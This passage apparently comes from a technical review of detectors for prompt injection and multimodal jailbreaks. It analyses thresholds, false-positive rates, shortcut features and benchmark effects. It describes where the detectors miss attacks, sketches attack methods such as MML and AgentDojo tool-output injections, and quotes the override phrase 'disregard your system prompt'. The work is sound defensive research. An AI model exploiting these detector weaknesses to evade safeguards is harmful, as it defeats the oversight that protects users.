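For indirect injections, the oracle threshold is set on BIPIA's own safe documents, and it made detection much worse. With it, ProtectAI-v2 missed 98.3% of the harmful attacks and 99.3% of the hijacks. Some safe documents scored so high that flagging only 1% of all safe documents required a threshold that rounds to 1.000. AUROC was 0.444 on the harmful set and 0.424 on the hijack set, so a random safe document scored above a random attack more often than not. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, because it does not change how the documents are ranked. The deepset threshold missed fewer attacks, but only by flagging two-fifths of the safe documents.

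The larger Prompt Guard ranked harmful injections fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.894, but its oracle threshold missed 68.3% of them. This happened because a few safe documents scored higher than most of the attacks, and at a 1% false-positive budget those few determine the threshold. On hijacks, where its AUROC was 0.625, the larger Prompt Guard missed 96.0%.

Biswas also tested a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a judge. The model was asked whether an input contained an injection, and its score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". With a threshold from deepset, the judge missed 80.5% of hijacks but flagged only 0.1% of the safe documents, and its AUROC was 0.909. Biswas attributes the misses entirely to a misplaced threshold. A lower threshold would catch more attacks, but perhaps not most of them at a low false-positive rate. If the scores followed normal curves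 with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would give a detection rate of only about 33% at a 1% false-positive rate.

A further experiment suggests why the other detectors rank hijacks so poorly. Biswas ran the detectors on harmlessly worded instructions, both alone and inside ordinary documents. ProtectAI-v2's average score fell from 0.523 to 0.070 when the instructions were inside documents, even though that placement is what makes them indirect injections. Both Prompt Guard models scored the instructions below 0.05 in both settings. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to alarming content, not to instructions appearing where they do not belong.

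All of these indirect attacks came from BIPIA, and other indirect attacks can be easier to detect. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on several benchmarks, setting the threshold separately for each benchmark to give a 1% false-positive rate on its safe data. On BIPIA, the larger Prompt Guard caught 10.4% of attacks and ProtectAI-v2 caught 0.7%, which fits Biswas's results. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in the output of an agent's tools, the larger Prompt Guard caught 69.4%, but ProtectAI-v2 caught only 0.5%. AgentDojo's attacks are openly addressed to the model and resemble direct injections. The category "indirect injection" is therefore too broad to predict whether a detector will work.

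### Longer documents

Documents are often longer than prompts, which can raise the false-positive rate even if every passage is as harmless as before. Many detectors split a long text into windows and flag the whole text if any window exceeds the threshold. If each of *N* safe windows has a probability *p* of a false alarm, and the windows are independent, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

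*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a 1% false-positive rate per window becomes 98% for the document. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require about 0.0025% per window. The real increase would be smaller if false alarms overlap, as with the combined signals described earlier.

The detector in that study had an AUROC of at least 0.9978 at every length up to 2,000 words, but its false-positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rose with length. The threshold therefore did not carry over to longer texts, even though the detector still ranked them well. Length does not explain Biswas's results, because the longest indirect injection there had 206 tokens and fitted into a single window.

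### How confident are the misses?

Some services treat a very low score as strong evidence that a prompt is safe. To measure the danger of this, Biswas defines severity, *S*, using each attack's score *p*:

*S* = the average of (1 − *p*) over all attacks with *p* < τ

Three missed attacks with scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 would give a severity of 0.98. In Biswas's tests, severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every kind of attack, except for one case that had too few misses to measure.

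The low thresholds explain much of this. A missed attack must score below τ, so *S* is always greater than 1 − τ. At the larger Prompt Guard's threshold of 0.004, severity must exceed 0.996. Biswas therefore also checked the scores themselves. Missed attacks averaged between about 0.001 and 0.007, two to thirty times below the threshold. A service that sent only uncertain cases to a human reviewer, such as those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, would not have caught these attacks.

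The usual calibration error can hide this problem because it averages over all inputs, most of which are safe. On the harmful indirect set, the larger Prompt Guard had a low pooled calibration error of 0.062, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. Every attack should ideally score 1, so the average attack scored 0.093.

The set contains 60 attacks and 778 safe documents, 838 inputs in all. The attacks' contribution to the pooled error is at most

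(60 / 838) × 0.907 ≈ 0.065

This is almost the same as the published 0.062. The small difference probably arises because safe documents score slightly above zero, which offsets part of the error when they are averaged with attacks. If only one input in 1,000 were an attack, the same failure would add at most 0.0009 to the pooled error, so a detector with this failure looks better when attacks are rarer. Studies of guard models' calibration usually report the pooled error.

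### Opposite failures in code and legal text

A change of subject can also move the two error rates in different directions. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors on general prompts and tested them on medical, legal, financial and programming text, with 250 safe inputs and 250 attacks in each field. One detector was DistilBERT, a small language model, and another was a linear classifier based on word frequencies. The table gives their results at a threshold of 0.5.

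| Field | DistilBERT: FPR | DistilBERT: detection | Word frequencies: FPR | Word frequencies: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Finance | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Code | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

In code, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks and raised few false alarms. In legal text, it caught nearly every attack but flagged a quarter of the safe inputs. No single threshold adjustment can fix both problems, because lowering the threshold to catch more attacks in code would produce even more false alarms in legal text. The false-alarm rate in legal text is imprecise, since it varied widely across five training runs (a standard deviation of 20 percentage points). However, the word-frequency classifier, whose results do not vary between runs, had almost the same rate.

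### Safe prompts that mention attacks

People who write about security use many of the same words as attackers. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject to measure how often detectors flag safe prompts because of such trigger words. ProtectAI-v2 and the first version of Prompt Guard both classified a harmless sentence containing "ignore" as an attack.

False alarms are more likely when a prompt contains several trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from zero to 2.7%, which was only three prompts.

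NotInject can also change which detector appears best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested detectors on three outside datasets that were not used for training or threshold selection. Fine-tuned language models did best overall, but a word-frequency model remained competitive on the dataset that used NotInject for its safe prompts.

Shire and Kim tested detectors on 872 safe prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics from three public collections, including real chatbot conversations, and on 600 that they wrote themselves. Their best detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data and flagged 1.2% of the safe prompts there. It flagged 31.4% of the prompts from the public collections and 48.1% of those Shire and Kim wrote. These prompts were chosen to be difficult, so the rates do not predict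 false alarms in general traffic, but they matter for a service used by security staff.

With the word-frequency classifier, this can happen because words such as "tool", "internal", "disregard" and "system" strongly raise its score. Terms for overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of the public security prompts, and the classifier gave a score of 0.717 to a question about why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase. Even a plain list of keywords and patterns, which caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data, flagged 22.9% of the safe security prompts.

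Moving the threshold helps little. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of the safe security prompts at 0.9 or higher and 62.8% at 0.1 or lower, so most false alarms were far above the threshold, where real attacks also score. Among thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-positive rate on the public security prompts averaged 22.6% over the five runs.

In five runs that differed only in random seed, the thresholds that maximised F1 on validation data were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, but F1 on the test data was nearly identical. Few scores fell in the middle of the scale, so the choice of threshold made little difference on ordinary data. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's evaluation of its own detector, similarly reports thresholds from 0.20 to 0.65 across five training splits, with F1 between 98.5% and 98.7%. A published threshold may therefore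 be of little use to someone who retrains the same detector.

Shire and Kim also added 419 safe prompts with security language to the training data. DeBERTa's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on their own prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. The added prompts resembled their own, so the detector had apparently learned to recognise that style. Testing only on their own prompts would have made the problem look solved.

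### Leaving out a whole dataset

A detector can seem to handle new attacks if its test data come from the same datasets as its training data. Fomin repeated the held-out-dataset test, described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, on three more language models.

| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
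| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The ordinary test overstated AUROC by 0.08 to 0.17 and did not predict which model's AUROC would fall most. Results for individual datasets varied even more. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier on Llama-3.1-8B caught 90.8% of AdvBench's harmful requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench's. It flagged 0.4% of Dolly's safe prompts and 17.4% of a collection of Enron business emails. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

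The best threshold also depended on the dataset, ranging from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav, another injection dataset. Using 0.5 instead of 0.01 on BIPIA lowered F1 by 17 percentage points.

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Fomin broke the hidden states down into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A classifier gives each feature a weight, *w*. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset *i* in turn and calculated how much of the weight remained in the worst case:

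*r* = the smallest value of *w*₍without *i*₎ / *w*

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it kept no more than half of its weight when a particular dataset was left out, because its value depended on that dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. Some only identified a dataset, for instance by its email formatting. Others were more common in unsafe prompts and so looked like real signs of an attack. One of these kept 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

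Shortcuts may not be the main cause of the drop in AUROC. Removing all 14 from the Llama classifier changed AUROC by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried the same information. Six other remedies tried on Llama, including giving small datasets more weight, did not close the gap either.

Released detectors can have the same weakness. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B was 91% accurate on public benchmark prompts but 34% accurate on 145 newly written ones. The public prompts may have been in the model's training data.

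Liu could check this directly for PIGuard because its training data is published. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. Its training data contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. These did not include the specific attacks in the test, but the test attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

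Training a detector on an attack's wording was not enough for it to catch the attack reliably in a new setting. PIGuard's training data included 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 in the tool outputs of a simulated shop, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, was trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sets checked.

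The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was more consistent across two benchmarks than their ranking by detection rate. Liu ranked the detectors on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates a shop and an airline, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.67 for false-positive rates at the default threshold and 0.28 for detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. ProtectAI-v2's false-positive rate still differed between the benchmarks, at 30.1% of safe tool outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. Because one flag can stop an agent's whole task, ProtectAI-v2 would have blocked 69.1% of attack-free tasks on AgentDojo.

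## What happens when the safe or unsafe half of an image-and-text benchmark is exchanged?

Attackers can use images to get around the refusals of language models that accept both images and text. Researchers usually test detectors of these attacks on a dataset of unsafe inputs combined with a dataset of safe ones. Replacing either half can change the results considerably. One detector flagged at most 2.2% of the safe inputs in any of five collections when its training data included one safe dataset, but up to 34.6% when it included another. For a different detector, replacing the safe test inputs lowered the detection rate on one model from almost 100% to 49%, at a 1% false-positive rate.

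### The usual datasets

The table describes three common unsafe datasets and two safe ones.

| Dataset | Label | Contents | Typical item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | unsafe | 5,040 pairs of text and image in 13 scenarios | A harmful question with a picture related to it |
| FigStep | unsafe | 500 questions on 10 forbidden topics | A picture of a written harmful instruction, with a harmless typed prompt |
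| JailBreakV-28K | unsafe | 20,000 text jailbreaks and 8,000 image-based attacks | A jailbreak prompt written for text-only models, shown with an image |
| MM-Vet | safe | 218 questions that test combinations of six skills | An open question about a picture |
| MM-Bench | safe | Multiple-choice questions | A question about a picture with the options A, B, C and D |

*JailDAM* (Nian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired all three unsafe datasets with MM-Vet alone, giving 528 unsafe and 218 safe test inputs. MM-Vet and MM-Bench are designed to measure what models can do with images and, like Dolly and Alpaca, are not safety datasets.

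### Differences other than harm

The two halves of such a benchmark differ in more than harm. For example, MM-Bench questions offer the options A to D, and FigStep prompts do not. A detector that flagged every input without those options would separate the two datasets perfectly, but it would also flag an open question about someone's holiday photo. The images differ too, since every FigStep image shows written instructions. A high AUROC on this pair could therefore come from the answer format, the style of the images or the harmful content.

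Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, trained linear classifiers to separate a safe dataset from an unsafe one, using the hidden states of four models that accept images, one layer at a time. For nearly every layer, accuracy was close to 100% on held-out items from the same two datasets. When they tested the classifiers on other safe and unsafe datasets, the accuracy for every layer of Janus-Pro fell below 80% on at least one of them.

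Researchers can remove some of these differences when they build the data. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* took its safe training questions from GQA, a visual reasoning dataset, and its unsafe ones from AdvBench. The same image generator produced images for both, so image style could not reveal the label. The wording could still reveal it, because GQA contains short questions, such as whether a vehicle is tall, while AdvBench contains mostly instructions.

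### How the JailNeurons detector works

Gan and colleagues thought single-layer classifiers failed on new datasets because most of a layer's neurons are unrelated to jailbreaks. Their detector, JDJN, uses only neurons that appear to help a jailbreak succeed.

To find them, the researchers take jailbreak prompts that produced harmful replies. They assign each neuron in a layer a number *m* between 0 and 1 and multiply its output by 1 − *m* before it reaches the next layer. A neuron with an output of 3 and an *m* of 0.5 would pass on 1.5. They then search for the values of *m* that minimise

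*λ* × (sum of all *m*) + loss for the reply "Sorry"

The second term is low when the model is likely to refuse. The first term keeps most values of *m* near zero, so only the neurons that matter for turning the reply into a refusal get large values. Neurons whose *m* exceeds a cutoff (0.4 or 0.2, depending on the model) count as JailNeurons. They make up less than 2% of all neurons.

A test on 500 successful attacks supports the selection. Switching off the JailNeurons in one layer raised the average probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 0.20 on Janus-Pro and to between 0.25 and 0.46 on LLaVA. Switching off five times as many random neurons never raised it above 0.005.

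The detector collects the outputs of the JailNeurons from every fifth layer, or every third on some models. A linear support vector machine then learns to separate safe inputs from jailbreaks by looking for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Both groups of training examples are reference data, as defined earlier.

### Training with different safe inputs

Gan and colleagues trained three versions of the detector for LLaVA. All three used jailbreaks from JailBreakV-28K, but the safe data came from MM-Vet for one, MM-Bench for another, and ordinary text prompts without images for the third. The table shows how many safe inputs each version flagged. ScreenSpot and AndroidControl contain tasks for agents that operate a computer or phone by looking at its screen.

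| Safe training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | ScreenSpot | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

Every version did well on new items from its own safe dataset, so testing only on those items would not have shown any difference between them.

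These tests retrained the classifier each time rather than only moving a threshold. The JailNeurons probably stayed the same, since the search for them uses only jailbreak prompts, but the new safe examples changed the classifier's boundary and therefore every input's score. An operator who kept one classifier and reset its threshold on MM-Bench might get quite different false-positive rates.

The researchers think two of the safe datasets gave the classifier a shortcut. MM-Bench limits the model to four possible answers, and the text prompts have no images, whereas the open questions in MM-Vet are closer to what people normally ask such models. The results on two other models only partly fit this explanation.

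| Model | Safe training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | MM-Vet | 0.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | MM-Bench | 42.3% | 0.0% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | Text prompts | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | MM-Vet | 0.0% | 9.2% | 4.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | MM-Bench | 73.4% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | Text prompts | 7.2% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

Training with MM-Bench transferred badly on all three models. When trained with text prompts, the classifier on Qwen2-VL flagged only 4.5% of MM-Vet and 0.5% of MM-Bench. If it had simply learned to treat images as unsafe, it would have flagged almost all of these safe inputs and transferred at least as badly as it did when trained with MM-Bench. The classifier could use the presence of an image as a shortcut in each case, but how much it did so depended on the model.

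MM-Vet was the best of the three choices, but these tests cannot show why, because it differs from the others in format, variety and source. Using MM-Vet was also not enough by itself. When Gan and colleagues trained on the same data but used all neurons instead of the JailNeurons, the detector for LLaVA flagged 44.2% of the text prompts.

### How far does the 2.2% hold?

Gan and colleagues conclude that JDJN generalises well to unfamiliar safe data. Results on the five safe datasets in the LLaVA test support this for ordinary benchmark questions, but those datasets omit many of the inputs most likely to cause false alarms. The version trained with MM-Vet was also tested on XSTest and OR-Bench, the two collections of safe prompts that look dangerous. It flagged 17% of XSTest and 39% of OR-Bench on LLaVA, and 9% and 28% on Janus-Pro.

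The researchers regard these two as stress tests that reveal little about everyday use, and note that some commercial models refuse even more of OR-Bench. That is fair for average traffic, but their own review of errors includes a harmless request for key events of the Second World War, taken from the ordinary text prompts. A history teacher might see far more false alarms than the 1.9% average for that dataset.

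Some of the test sets were also small. MM-Vet has 218 items, and training used four-fifths of them, which leaves about 44 for testing. If the true false-positive rate were 6.6%, a sample of 44 would contain no false positives one time in twenty.

The settings of the detector also matter. On Janus-Pro, the share of text prompts flagged depended strongly on the cutoff for choosing JailNeurons:

| Cutoff for *m* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
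|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts flagged | 31.8% | 4.4% | 8.2% | 15.3% | 18.8% | 28.8% |

Replacing "Sorry" with "Unfortunately" in the search for neurons raised the rate at a cutoff of 0.2 from 4.4% to 27.8%. Gan and colleagues compared cutoffs by their lowest accuracy on any of six test datasets, including those meant to be unfamiliar, and their main results use the cutoffs that did best. Someone choosing a cutoff before seeing the new data might not have chosen 0.2, so the published rates are probably somewhat optimistic.

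### Training with different attacks

Gan and colleagues also kept MM-Vet as the safe training data and swapped the jailbreaks. The table shows detection rates at a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The JAMLLM attack makes small, calculated changes to an image.

| Model | Training attacks | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | JailBreakV-28K | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
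| LLaVA | FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | JailBreakV-28K | 99.6% | 100% | 85.3% |
| Janus-Pro | FigStep | 83.8% | 100% | 77.6% |

The detector missed many more attacks when its training data contained only FigStep. As with the safe datasets, this involved training a new detector rather than changing the threshold of an old one. This time the JailNeurons could change too, because the search for them starts from the training attacks.

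The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of attacks in JailBreakV-28K. These include FigStep itself, so the 100% on FigStep does not show that the detector can handle a new attack. Accordingly, 96% to 98% of the JailNeurons found with FigStep also appear among those found with JailBreakV-28K.

JAMLLM is a better test because only 43% to 48% of its JailNeurons are among those from JailBreakV-28K, and detection on LLaVA was still 94.2%. But JAMLLM is a single attack, and the researchers generated both their JAMLLM and FigStep samples from AdvBench requests, so the test changes the attack method more than the attacker's goal.

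### A threshold from one safe dataset

The tests of LoD ("learning to detect") come closer to testing the threshold itself. LoD trains on safe inputs and openly harmful requests but needs no jailbreaks. It first applies a linear classifier to the hidden states at each layer of the protected model to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe. It then keeps only the layers where the classifier was at least 90% accurate on validation data. This gives a list of probabilities, *S*, one for each layer it keeps.

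An autoencoder, a small neural network, then compresses the list and tries to rebuild it. Its training data consist of 320 safe inputs, so it should rebuild the lists of safe inputs well and unusual lists badly. The score is the total squared error:

score = (*S*₁ − *Ŝ*₁)² + (*S*₂ − *Ŝ*₂)² + … + (*S*ₙ − *Ŝ*ₙ)²

*Ŝ* is the list rebuilt by the autoencoder. If the probabilities at three layers are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and the autoencoder returns 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is (0.9 − 0.3)², or 0.36.

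*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* set each model's threshold at the 90th percentile of its scores on about 200 safe items from MOAT, another benchmark of image questions. The thresholds were 0.075 for LLaVA, 0.071 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.041 for CogVLM. The test used 400 safe items from SEED-Bench, a third benchmark, and attacks built mostly from MM-SafetyBench.

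F1 was 0.988 on LLaVA, 0.985 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.995 on CogVLM. Each model's F1 was identical for all five attacks because every attack scored above the threshold. The lowest-scoring attack on LLaVA, for example, scored 0.078. With perfect detection, F1 depends only on the false alarms, and the published values imply about 10, 12 and 4 of them among 400 safe items. The false-positive rates were therefore between 1% and 3%, although a threshold at the 90th percentile should allow 10%. The threshold was too strict for SEED-Bench, but it missed no attacks because there was a gap between the scores of most safe inputs and those of the attacks.

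The researchers also varied the percentile from the 10th to the 99th. LoD's F1 rose steadily and stayed above that of five other detectors, which they take as a sign that the choice of percentile matters little. They also blame the other detectors' low F1 on thresholds that do not generalise. That can't fully explain the low F1, because some of those detectors ranked the attacks badly. On LLaVA, GradSafe had an F1 of zero for an attack called UMK, but its AUROC for that attack was 0.056, so nearly all the safe inputs scored higher than the attacks and a new threshold would not have helped much.

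### The same detector with new safe inputs

A sweep over percentiles tests different thresholds from one safe dataset, but not the effect of switching to another dataset. On LLaVA, the highest MOAT score was 0.102, so no percentile of MOAT could give a higher threshold. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, a revised account of LoD, instead used about 100 items from MM-Vet2, an expanded version of MM-Vet, and the 90th percentile on LLaVA was 0.253. On the other two models, the MM-Vet2 thresholds were about five times as high as the MOAT ones.

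The revised tests also replaced SEED-Bench with 400 other MM-Vet2 items. The next table gives F1 first for the old combination (MOAT for calibration, SEED-Bench for testing), then for the new one (MM-Vet2 for both).

| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOOD | 0.988 → 0.908 | 0.985 → 0.939 | 0.995 → 0.886 |
| HADES | 0.988 → 0.963 | 0.985 → 0.957 | 0.995 → 0.941 |
| MML | 0.988 → 0.955 | 0.985 → 0.951 | 0.995 → 0.906 |
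| VAJM | 0.988 → 0.957 | 0.985 → 0.951 | 0.995 → 0.928 |
| UMK | 0.988 → 0.953 | 0.985 → 0.931 | 0.995 → 0.933 |

F1 fell only moderately, partly because the threshold changed with the safe data. The new F1 scores imply false-positive rates of roughly 8% to 13%, close to the 10% expected when calibration and test items come from the same source.

Neither account of LoD reports how the MOAT threshold would perform on MM-Vet2, but the published score statistics allow an estimate. On all three models, the average score of safe MM-Vet2 items was above the MOAT threshold (0.107 against 0.075 on LLaVA). A few extreme items can raise an average, so the spread matters too. If the scores follow a gamma distribution with the published means and standard deviations, the MOAT thresholds would flag 43% of the safe MM-Vet2 items on LLaVA, 44% on Qwen2.5-VL and 52% on CogVLM. The gamma distribution is a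 common choice for non-negative values with a long upper tail.

The thresholds from MM-Vet2 provide a check on this estimate. They are meant to have 90% of the scores below them, and the same three curves put 88% to 93% there. The curves therefore describe the upper part of the scores reasonably well, and a false-positive rate of 40% or more is plausible. At that rate, a threshold that flagged at most 3% of SEED-Bench would be unusable on questions like those in MM-Vet2.

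### High AUROC, fewer attacks caught

Changing the safe data also affected the ranking. With SEED-Bench, LoD's average AUROC was 0.9999 on every model. With MM-Vet2, it was 0.980 on LLaVA, 0.982 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.968 on CogVLM for the same five attacks. These values are still high, but the difference is large at a strict threshold. The table shows detection rates with SEED-Bench and with MM-Vet2, each at a threshold that flags 1% of the safe test items.

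| Attack | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JOOD | 99.8% → 44.3% | 99.8% → 81.5% | 100% → 76.7% |
| HADES | 100% → 98.0% | 100% → 98.3% | 100% → 99.8% |
| MML | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| VAJM | 100% → 79.7% | 100% → 99.5% | 100% → 93.8% |
| UMK | 100% → 22.3% | 100% → 79.0% | 100% → 89.5% |
| Average | 100% → 49% | 100% → 72% | 100% → 72% |

The difference comes from MM-Vet2's safe items rather than from harder attacks. A small share of these items score very high, and the threshold has to be above nearly all of them to keep the false-positive rate at 1%.

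The choice of threshold matters most for MML, an attack that mirrors the text in an image, adds a scrambled list of its words, and asks the model to reconstruct the request. Its scores on LLaVA fell between 0.44 and 0.54. LoD caught every MML attack at the 10% threshold of 0.253, which is below that range, and none at the 1% threshold, which is above it. MTK's results on SAA prompts changed just as abruptly when the threshold crossed a cluster of scores.

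One high-scoring safe item asks the model to write Python code that draws a figure similar to the one in the picture. It scored higher than an MML attack. The researchers suggest that turning a picture into code is harmless but unlike the safe training data, which consist of simple visual questions.

They also scored safe questions on art, computer science and mathematics from MMMU, a collection of university-level problems. The average scores were similar to MM-Vet2's and well below the attacks' averages, which they take as evidence that LoD does not just react to complex or unfamiliar questions. But comparing averages does not give a false-positive rate. On all three models, the average scores for computer science and mathematics were above the MOAT threshold, though below the one from MM-Vet2. Art questions scored lower on average, so an operator serving programmers might need a different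 threshold from one serving art students.

### Why detectors trained on safe data flag unfamiliar inputs

LoD's autoencoder learns what safe inputs look like and flags inputs that don't fit that pattern. JailDAM works similarly, but without access to the protected model. GPT-4o generates about 40 short phrases for each category of harm, such as "data breaches" for privacy. CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common form, turns these phrases into a memory bank. The detector compares each new text and image with every entry in the bank. An autoencoder trained on safe inputs then tries to rebuild the resulting list of similarities, and the detector treats a large error as a sign of harm.

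Nian and colleagues flag an input if the error exceeds a "predefined threshold", but give no rule for choosing it. They evaluate the detector mainly by AUROC, which was about 0.95 to 0.96 on the three unsafe datasets.

A fixed threshold would have another problem because JailDAM changes its memory during use, replacing rarely used entries with new ones taken from incoming inputs. This raised AUROC on MM-SafetyBench from 0.904 to 0.947. But the memory bank is reference data, so changing it can also change the scores of safe inputs. The same question could pass at first and later exceed the threshold, depending on what other users had sent in between.

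JailDAM-D, a version of JailDAM, must decide which prompts are suspicious so that it can add a warning to them. Its precision, measured by whether the protected model refused, was usually about 0.98. All the safe test inputs came from MM-Vet, so this result does not show whether unfamiliar safe inputs would trigger the warning.

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained only on safe data, known as one-class detectors, often confuse unfamiliar safe inputs with attacks. According to a summary of the study on the website Paper Notes, JailDAM's precision fell from 94.9% to 56.9% when the test included new kinds of safe data, such as questions about medical images. A larger share of safe inputs may explain some of that drop, but AUROC also fell, from 0.913 to 0.706.

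### Comparing an input with both groups

Hua and colleagues' remedy, representational contrastive scoring (RCS), uses unsafe examples too. It takes the hidden state of the input's last token at one middle layer of the protected model. A small network compresses this to 256 numbers in a way that moves safe and unsafe training examples apart. One version, KCD, then computes

score = distance to the *k*-th nearest safe example − distance to the *k*-th nearest unsafe example

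with *k* = 50. The other version, MCD, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each training dataset and subtracts the distance to the nearest unsafe dataset from the distance to the nearest safe one.

Suppose a medical question is 8 units from the safe examples and 12 from the unsafe ones. A one-class detector that flags everything more than 5 units from the safe examples would flag it. The contrastive score is 8 − 12 = −4, which suggests that the question is safe, because it is unusual but closer to the safe examples. An attack at distances of 8 and 3 would score +5. The one-class detector cannot distinguish the two inputs, because both are 8 units from the safe examples.

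The table gives the results on LLaVA from a test with unfamiliar attacks and safe inputs, as Paper Notes reports them.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCS, version MCD | 0.986 | 15.2% | 91.0% |
| RCS, version KCD | 0.977 | 10.1% | 92.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.901 | 16.8% | 81.6% |
| JailDAM | 0.789 | 27.1% | 71.7% |
| GradSafe | 0.754 | 64.9% | 66.5% |

RCS ranked the inputs much better than JailDAM, which supports using unsafe examples. However, RCS also uses the protected model's hidden states, while JailDAM relies on CLIP. In an easier test, a one-class detector that used LLaVA's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.994, compared with 0.953 for JailDAM. Part of RCS's advantage may therefore come from the hidden states.

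The version with the highest AUROC still flagged 15.2% of the safe inputs, only slightly fewer than HiddenDetect. Hua and colleagues set the threshold on part of the training data with the rule described earlier, which combines balanced accuracy and F1 but does not limit false positives. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.986 would correspond to a detection rate of about 93% at a 5% false-positive rate. A higher threshold might therefore have removed most of the false positives while missing only modestly more unsafe inputs, but finding it would have required safe examples similar to the new ones.

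The false-positive rates also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 to 6 percentage points for both versions of RCS, so an operator could not have relied on getting KCD's 10.1% average in any single run.

Unsafe examples can also introduce confounds. If the unsafe group contains many FigStep pictures, a safe screenshot full of text may be closer to that group than to a collection of holiday photos, which would push its contrastive score toward unsafe. A safe input that is far from both groups is also hard to classify, because a small difference between two large distances decides the result. RCS can also do far worse on other models and data, as it did when Azov and colleagues reran KCD on SmolVLM2.

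## Can one threshold serve both text and images, or several models?

A single threshold usually does not work for both text and images, or for several models. The detector SALLIE caught only about a third of the image attacks on the model Phi-3.5 when its image threshold was 0.90, a compromise between two models. Lowering the threshold to 0.68 raised detection to 97.5%, with no false alarms among 460 safe images. On two other models, resetting the image threshold brought no improvement.

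### How SALLIE scores an input

Azov and colleagues first posted SALLIE in April 2026. A revised version separates the effect of the threshold from the effects of the detector's other settings.

SALLIE's reference data pool 41,684 text prompts and 22,244 inputs with images. For a new input, the detector takes the hidden state of the last token at one layer of the protected model and finds the *k* nearest reference examples. It repeats this at *n* consecutive layers and calculates what share of all these neighbours are unsafe:

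score = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / (*n* × *k*)

Here *u*₁ is the number of unsafe neighbours at the first layer, and so on. If there are three neighbours at each of four layers, and 3, 2, 3 and 1 of them are unsafe, the score is 9/12, or 0.75. A threshold of 0.70 would flag this input, but a threshold of 0.90 would not.

The score depends on *k*, on the range of layers, and on whether the detector first compresses the hidden states to fewer numbers. Azov and colleagues considered 175 combinations of these settings and chose a combination separately for text and for images.

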